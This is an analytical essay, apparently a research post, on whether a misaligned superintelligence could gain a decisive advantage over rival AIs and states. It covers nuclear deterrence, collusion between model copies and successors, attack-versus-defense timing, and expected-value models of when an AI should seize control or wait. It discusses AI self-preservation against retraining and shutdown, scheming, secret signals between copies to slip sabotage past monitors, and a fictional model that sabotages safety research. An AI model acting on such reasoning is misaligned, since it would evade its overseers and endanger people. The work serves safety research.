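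A fast takeoff weakens this argument but does not remove it. Winter-Levy accepts that states could become temporarily vulnerable if AI advanced faster than they could adapt. They might not notice if the leader only got better at analyzing the satellite images and signals it already collected. But the physics of the ocean would not change, and human institutions would still need time to test new systems and revise their plans. An AI system acting on its own would not have to wait for those institutions, though it would still need access to the weapons.

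Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been money. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in space. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor today, but the leader's interceptors eventually cost only $100,000. That requires a hundredfold reduction, however. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, which would help the leader a lot but not decisively.

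Pimpale's projects would also take years and be visible from outside. A rival state one, three or six months behind would get similarly cheap engineering well before the leader finished, unless the gap had grown much larger by then. It could also build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI projects or try to negotiate. Nuclear weapons therefore seem likely to keep a determined state relevant even if it is several months behind.

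All of this assumes human states deterring each other. Nuclear weapons protect a rival AI system only if a state that has them is on its side. Deterrence might also work poorly against a misaligned AI system, which would have no population to protect. It would have something to lose only while it depended on data centers, power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war would destroy. A government would also have to know whom to threaten, which would be hard if the system was acting secretly from servers in the government's own country.

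### Can a company pull ahead of a state?

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "be able to win a war handily", and wrote that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. A company that kept its best technology to itself would earn less than competitors that sold theirs, so it could afford fewer chips. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending.

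Kokotajlo answered in his *Review* that he imagined a company taking over the US government, not fighting it, through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism and perhaps some underhanded methods. He usually assumed that AI systems had already taken over the company. He thought small groups often gain control of large ones, but he gave no figures, and the many small groups that try and fail attract less attention.

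Both could be right, since Christiano was comparing resources and Kokotajlo was describing a way to acquire them. If an AI system gained control of a nuclear-armed government, the government's weapons would protect the system instead of threatening it. Other nuclear states could still resist, so this would not be enough for world domination, but the company's small size would no longer matter.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if an intelligence explosion is likely, it may not give the leading company or state a decisive advantage, because the leader would have to stay in control of its AI, and very fast development makes losing control more likely. This is a good argument against racing to build superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out a misaligned superintelligence gaining a decisive advantage. Humans may fail to gain one precisely because their AI has, whether the nearest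 rival is one month behind or six.

The longer a takeover of the government takes, the more rival AI systems would help against it. Suppose a misaligned system needs four months to win over enough officials. A rival one month behind would reach the leader's starting level with three months left. A rival three months behind would reach it with one month left, and a rival six months behind would reach it two months too late. The leader would keep improving during those four months, so even the closest rival might miss its later moves. A rival would also need access to the right information, and officials who relied entirely on the leading company's AI might never ask a rival's system to look.

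## Would the first misaligned superintelligence be the leader, and when would it act?

Gan's model estimates how far ahead the leading system would be at the end of takeoff. The estimate applies to the first misaligned superintelligence only if that system is the leader and waits until takeoff ends to act.

### First misaligned or first overall?

Suppose three developers build superintelligences one after another, and each system has the same chance of being misaligned, regardless of whether the others are. The table shows how often the first misaligned system would also be the first superintelligence.

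| Chance that each system is misaligned | Chance that at least one of the three is | If so, chance that the leader's system is |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 88% | 57% |
| 25% | 58% | 43% |
| 10% | 27% | 37% |

The first misaligned superintelligence is probably the leader if misalignment is common, but if misalignment is rare, it is almost equally likely to come from any of the three developers.

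For comparison, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimated the chance that a model would perform well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. He put it at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained with the standard methods of the time. The chance of misalignment in a superintelligence should be higher, because scheming is only one form of misalignment and he thinks the risk grows as models become more powerful.

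The systems' chances of being misaligned would not be independent. A flaw in methods that all the developers share would probably affect the leader's system too, and the leader's system comes first. This raises the figure in the last column of every row, up to 100 percent if the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned.

The misaligned system would start behind only if the leading developer succeeded at alignment and a follower failed. That could happen if the leader used its lead to be careful while the follower skipped safety work to catch up. If the follower was three months behind, the aligned system would have three months at the top of Gan's scale to fix security flaws and look for signs of trouble before the misaligned one reached that level.

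However, a developer could lose its lead by taking the time to align its system. If it is three months ahead and stops for three months to do this work, a competitor with a misaligned system may catch up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention a possible "alignment tax", where the extra constraints on aligned systems might make them slightly less capable.

A misaligned system that starts behind also has less reason to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. By then many AI systems with very different values would be competing for power, so the model might get only a small share or nothing. A system that starts behind could still do a lot of damage. Gatlen, a blogger who wrote a long response to *AI 2027*, points out that a weaker Chinese system might get its government to threaten American AI companies or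 bomb their data centers.

### Which systems would be closest to it?

Several of the developer's other models would be closer in capability to the misaligned superintelligence than any other company's model.

| System | Ability compared with the misaligned system | Would it be a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Equal | Probably only if each copy cares about itself |
| A sibling, trained from the same base model | About equal | Depends on how further training changed each of them |
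| The developer's previous model | Slightly behind | Depends on whether they share goals |
| The developer's next model | Ahead | Depends on whether they share goals |
| A stolen copy | Equal at the time of the theft | Probably not, unless the thief changes its goals |
| Another American developer's model | Probably up to a few months behind | Probably, unless they share goals or make a deal |

Copies of a model have identical parameters, so they are equally capable. If they want the world to be a certain way, they all want the same thing and have no reason to fight. They might clash if each cared about its own survival or its own reward, but even then they could cooperate against a common obstacle, as OpenAI's internal agents did in the July 2026 hacking incident. Copies are therefore better thought of as part of the leader's strength than as near-peers.

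This is a problem for developers that use one copy of a model to check another's work. The copies could agree on a secret signal and let each other's sabotage through. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* lists such signals among the things a misaligned AI might reveal in return for payment.

The developer's previous model could be as close to the new system in capability as the nearest competitor's model. If it was finished a month before the end of takeoff, it would be as far behind as the model of a company that repeats the leader's path one month late. The previous model may also have better access, since it already runs on the developer's computers and is familiar with the developer's code. It may be the best system available for guarding against the new one if it is aligned, or for helping the new one if it is misaligned and shares the new system's goals.

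A stolen copy would begin with the original's goals as well as its abilities. A government that stole the leading model to create a rival to it might instead give the original an ally running on separate chips. If the government suspected a problem with the copy's goals, it could retrain the copy, but a scheming model would try to keep its goals by behaving as its trainers wanted. Carlsmith considers it far from obvious that this strategy would preserve the model's goals.

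The closest model from another developer would probably be American. Gatlen finds it inconsistent that *AI 2027* has a Chinese company close behind the leader while Anthropic and Google DeepMind play no part. He expects diffusion to keep the two American companies close, and says no company can quickly multiply its supply of top researchers. The lags measured in 2026 support his view.

### Would similar training give them similar goals?

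The systems closest to the leader in capability would offer little opposition if they shared its goals. Carlsmith illustrates this with future OpenAI models. GPT-6 cannot escape, but it can hide a flaw in some code that GPT-8 could later use to get out. If GPT-6 wants the world to contain more of some odd "data structure X", and is confident that GPT-8 will want this too, it has reason to plant the flaw without any deal between them. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's, or to those of a competitor's similarly trained model, than to a human's.

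Some evidence suggests that models become more alike as they grow. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how strongly various language models prefer some outcomes to others, and found that larger models had more similar preferences, including across different classes of model. It suggests that overlapping training data is the cause. This is only weak evidence about takeover, because models that give similar answers about outcomes might not act alike when they have a chance to seize power.

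Redwood Research is more doubtful that misaligned systems would share goals. If training picks each system's goals more or less at random from a wide range that produces good performance, two systems are unlikely to end up with the same ones. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between models. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* added that the chance of a match depends on the goal. An AI that wants to gather all available energy to answer lots of queries correctly might expect the next model to want this too. An AI that wants chimpanzees to have six fingers on one hand and four on the other should not expect the next model to share its goal.

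Even AI systems with the same kind of goal can come into conflict. If two systems each have the goal of getting as many chips as possible for themselves, any chip one gets is unavailable to the other.

Systems with different goals might still make a deal, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Gatlen doubts they could enforce it. The weaker AI has no good way to check whether the stronger one is deceiving it. He gives an example in which a fight has a 50 percent chance of destroying both sides, a 40 percent chance that the stronger wins and a 10 percent chance that the weaker wins. Both would have better odds if they drew lots, giving the stronger an 80 percent chance of surviving and the weaker 20 percent. But someone would have to make sure the loser was deleted, and no third party is powerful enough to do that.

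Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are also pessimistic about deals. They argue that each side has reason to lie about its strength, and that the stronger side would still be better off attacking later, whatever the weaker side concedes. Carlsmith discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI systems could inspect each other's code for binding promises. He thinks this assumes too much about neural networks only somewhat smarter than humans, since one network would have to be able to rewrite its own parameters and the other would have to be able to read them.

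It therefore seems more likely that the closest systems would all be misaligned than that they would agree on what to do. Humans could not trust these rivals, but the rivals might still expose or resist the leader for their own reasons.

### When could the first AI stop later ones?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time. The lag is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff. The attack time is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended opponent. The defense time is how long an AI needs to protect itself. If both takeoffs last equally long, the first AI wins when

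attack time < lag + defense time

Rearranging this gives the lead that the first AI needs:

lag > attack time − defense time

For example, if an attack takes four months and a defense takes two, a lead of more than two months is enough for the attack to succeed. A rival one month behind would have its defense ready after three months, before the attack finished. If a defense takes longer than an attack, the first AI only needs to move first.

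For a misaligned follower the condition is much harder to meet. It has to make up its lag before the leader's defense is ready, so it wins only if

attack time + lag < defense time

With a lag of three months, defense would have to take more than three months longer than attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate their model with somebody who is fairly sure that the lag will be months, while attacks take days and defenses take half as long. They assign probabilities to the possible orderings of the three times and get at least a 92 percent chance that the first AI could win. This is not a forecast, but it shows why the speed of attack matters so much. In another of their examples, with an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defense time of 3, the chance is only about 0.3 percent.

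They lean toward thinking defense will take longer than attack, because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when neither side invests much. Suppose a program has 100 equally obscure flaws and the attacker finds one. The attack works 99 percent of the time if the defender has fixed one flaw, but only 1 percent of the time if the defender has fixed 99. More investment can therefore shift the advantage to the defender, and a rival AI with plenty of chips could search for flaws at a very large scale.

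In the model, only the lag matters, not the speed of progress. Bostrom disagrees. In his example, one project leads another by six months and takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with most of the progress in the last three months. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff doesn't change any of their three times.

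Their reply works only if a finished defense stops every attacker, however capable. That seems unlikely when the attacker's AI is several times better at research. They agree that it is an open question whether relative capability should affect the odds of victory.

The model is also about disabling other AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war, so an AI that could stop all its successors and rivals might still be unable to take over the world.

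### Act now or wait?

The discussion so far has assumed that the misaligned system attacks as soon as it can, but it might do better to wait until its lead is larger. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the EA Forum, explains why waiting is risky for an AI still in its developer's hands. Further training might change its goals, which it would see as a catastrophe even if the new goals were just as strange to humans. Its developer might also fix its alignment, replace it with a better model, or abandon it for unrelated reasons, such as the board firing the chief executive. The author therefore suspects that the first AI to attempt a takeover could be less capable than people usually imagine, perhaps still below human level at many tasks.

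Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out one version of the choice. An AI earns a reward r at each step, and humans shut it down with probability p per step. It values a reward one step later at γ times as much as a reward now. It can also pay a one-time cost C to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. The two options are worth

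staying under control = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

seizing control = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of r per step, and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth about 50r to the AI. Seizing control is worth 99r minus whatever the AI loses in the attempt, and the AI acts if that loss is less than about 49r. Since the risk of shutdown never changes, it should act immediately or never.

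Saklakov assumes the attempt always succeeds, and he leaves out rival AIs. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the AI in his example would need at least a 51 percent chance of success, even if fighting had no other downside. And if its chance could improve, "immediately or never" would no longer be the only sensible options.

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50 percent chance of a successful takeover now. In three months its chance would be 80 percent if takeover were still possible, but there is a 40 percent chance that a rival or a successor will have made it impossible by then. Waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 chance overall, so it acts now. It would wait if that risk were below 37.5 percent.

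A close rival can therefore cause the leader to make its attempt earlier, when its advantage is smaller. The next table uses Gan's equations to show how the capability gap between the leader and followers that repeat its path depends on when the leader acts.

| When the leader acts | Leader's position | Gap to a rival one month late | Three months late | Six months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
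| Month 15 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Month 18 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

If the attempt comes at month 15 instead of month 18, the gap between the leader and a rival three months behind shrinks from 0.51 to 0.20. With equal chips, the leader's research is then about 1.6 times as fast as the rival's, instead of 3.2 times. The leader is also only halfway up the scale at month 15, so the system that makes the attempt might not be a superintelligence yet.

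The same steep climb can be a reason to wait. Suppose waiting three months would raise the AI's chance of success from 5 percent to 90 percent, but with a 40 percent risk of losing the opening in the meantime. Waiting would still give it a 54 percent chance overall (0.9 × 0.6), compared with 5 percent if it acted now. Rivals are likely to make the AI act sooner only if it already has a reasonable chance of success.

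Rivals that will soon be able to defend themselves give a misaligned AI a reason to hurry, but those that already can discourage it from attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that adding more AI systems favors defense, because an attacker has to divide its resources and beat every one of them. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages an attack, since an AI that might be behind is less likely to win and more likely to be attacked itself. Developers keep their best models private, so a misaligned system might well not know whether it was in the lead.

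The biggest threat to a misaligned superintelligence's plans could be its own developer's next model. A developer can replace its best model within weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Pro, while a competitor three months behind would take longer to catch up. Redwood Research describes a fictional scenario in which the first misaligned model, CoCo-Q, fully automates software engineering in March 2028. It cannot take over, so it never tries and instead quietly sabotages safety research. Its successor, CoCo-R, released that December, is also misaligned and takes over.

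CoCo-Q gains from this only if its successor wants similar things or chooses to repay it. CoCo-Q could try to shape the successor's goals, but Redwood points out that it would have to do this secretly, when its developer had failed at the same task while working openly. Redwood suggests that humans offer such a system a better deal, in which it gets resources of its own for admitting its misalignment and helping make later models safe.

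A misaligned AI could also delay building a more capable successor, which may let rivals catch up. Gatlen argues that the misaligned Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would hesitate to build its replacement before it could be sure of the replacement's goals. It might do slightly worse research than it could, or raise safety concerns about the new model. If Agent-4 did not trust its alignment work, Gatlen puts the chance of a delay of three months or more at 58 percent, based purely on intuition. A delay that long could erase the leading company's whole lead over its American competitors.

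Early systems may not weigh all this carefully, though commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about this. One expected some systems to try to break out early and others to wait, whether or not it was rational. Another expected reckless attempts from weak systems but thought any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of success would behave quite rationally.

A rational AI might not attempt a takeover at all. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that even small losses from violence can outweigh the benefits of a takeover if the AI could get most of what it wants through compromise. In the invented example, a reliable agreement would be better for the AI than acting now or waiting if it were worth more than half as much to the AI as a successful takeover, but making the agreement reliable is difficult.
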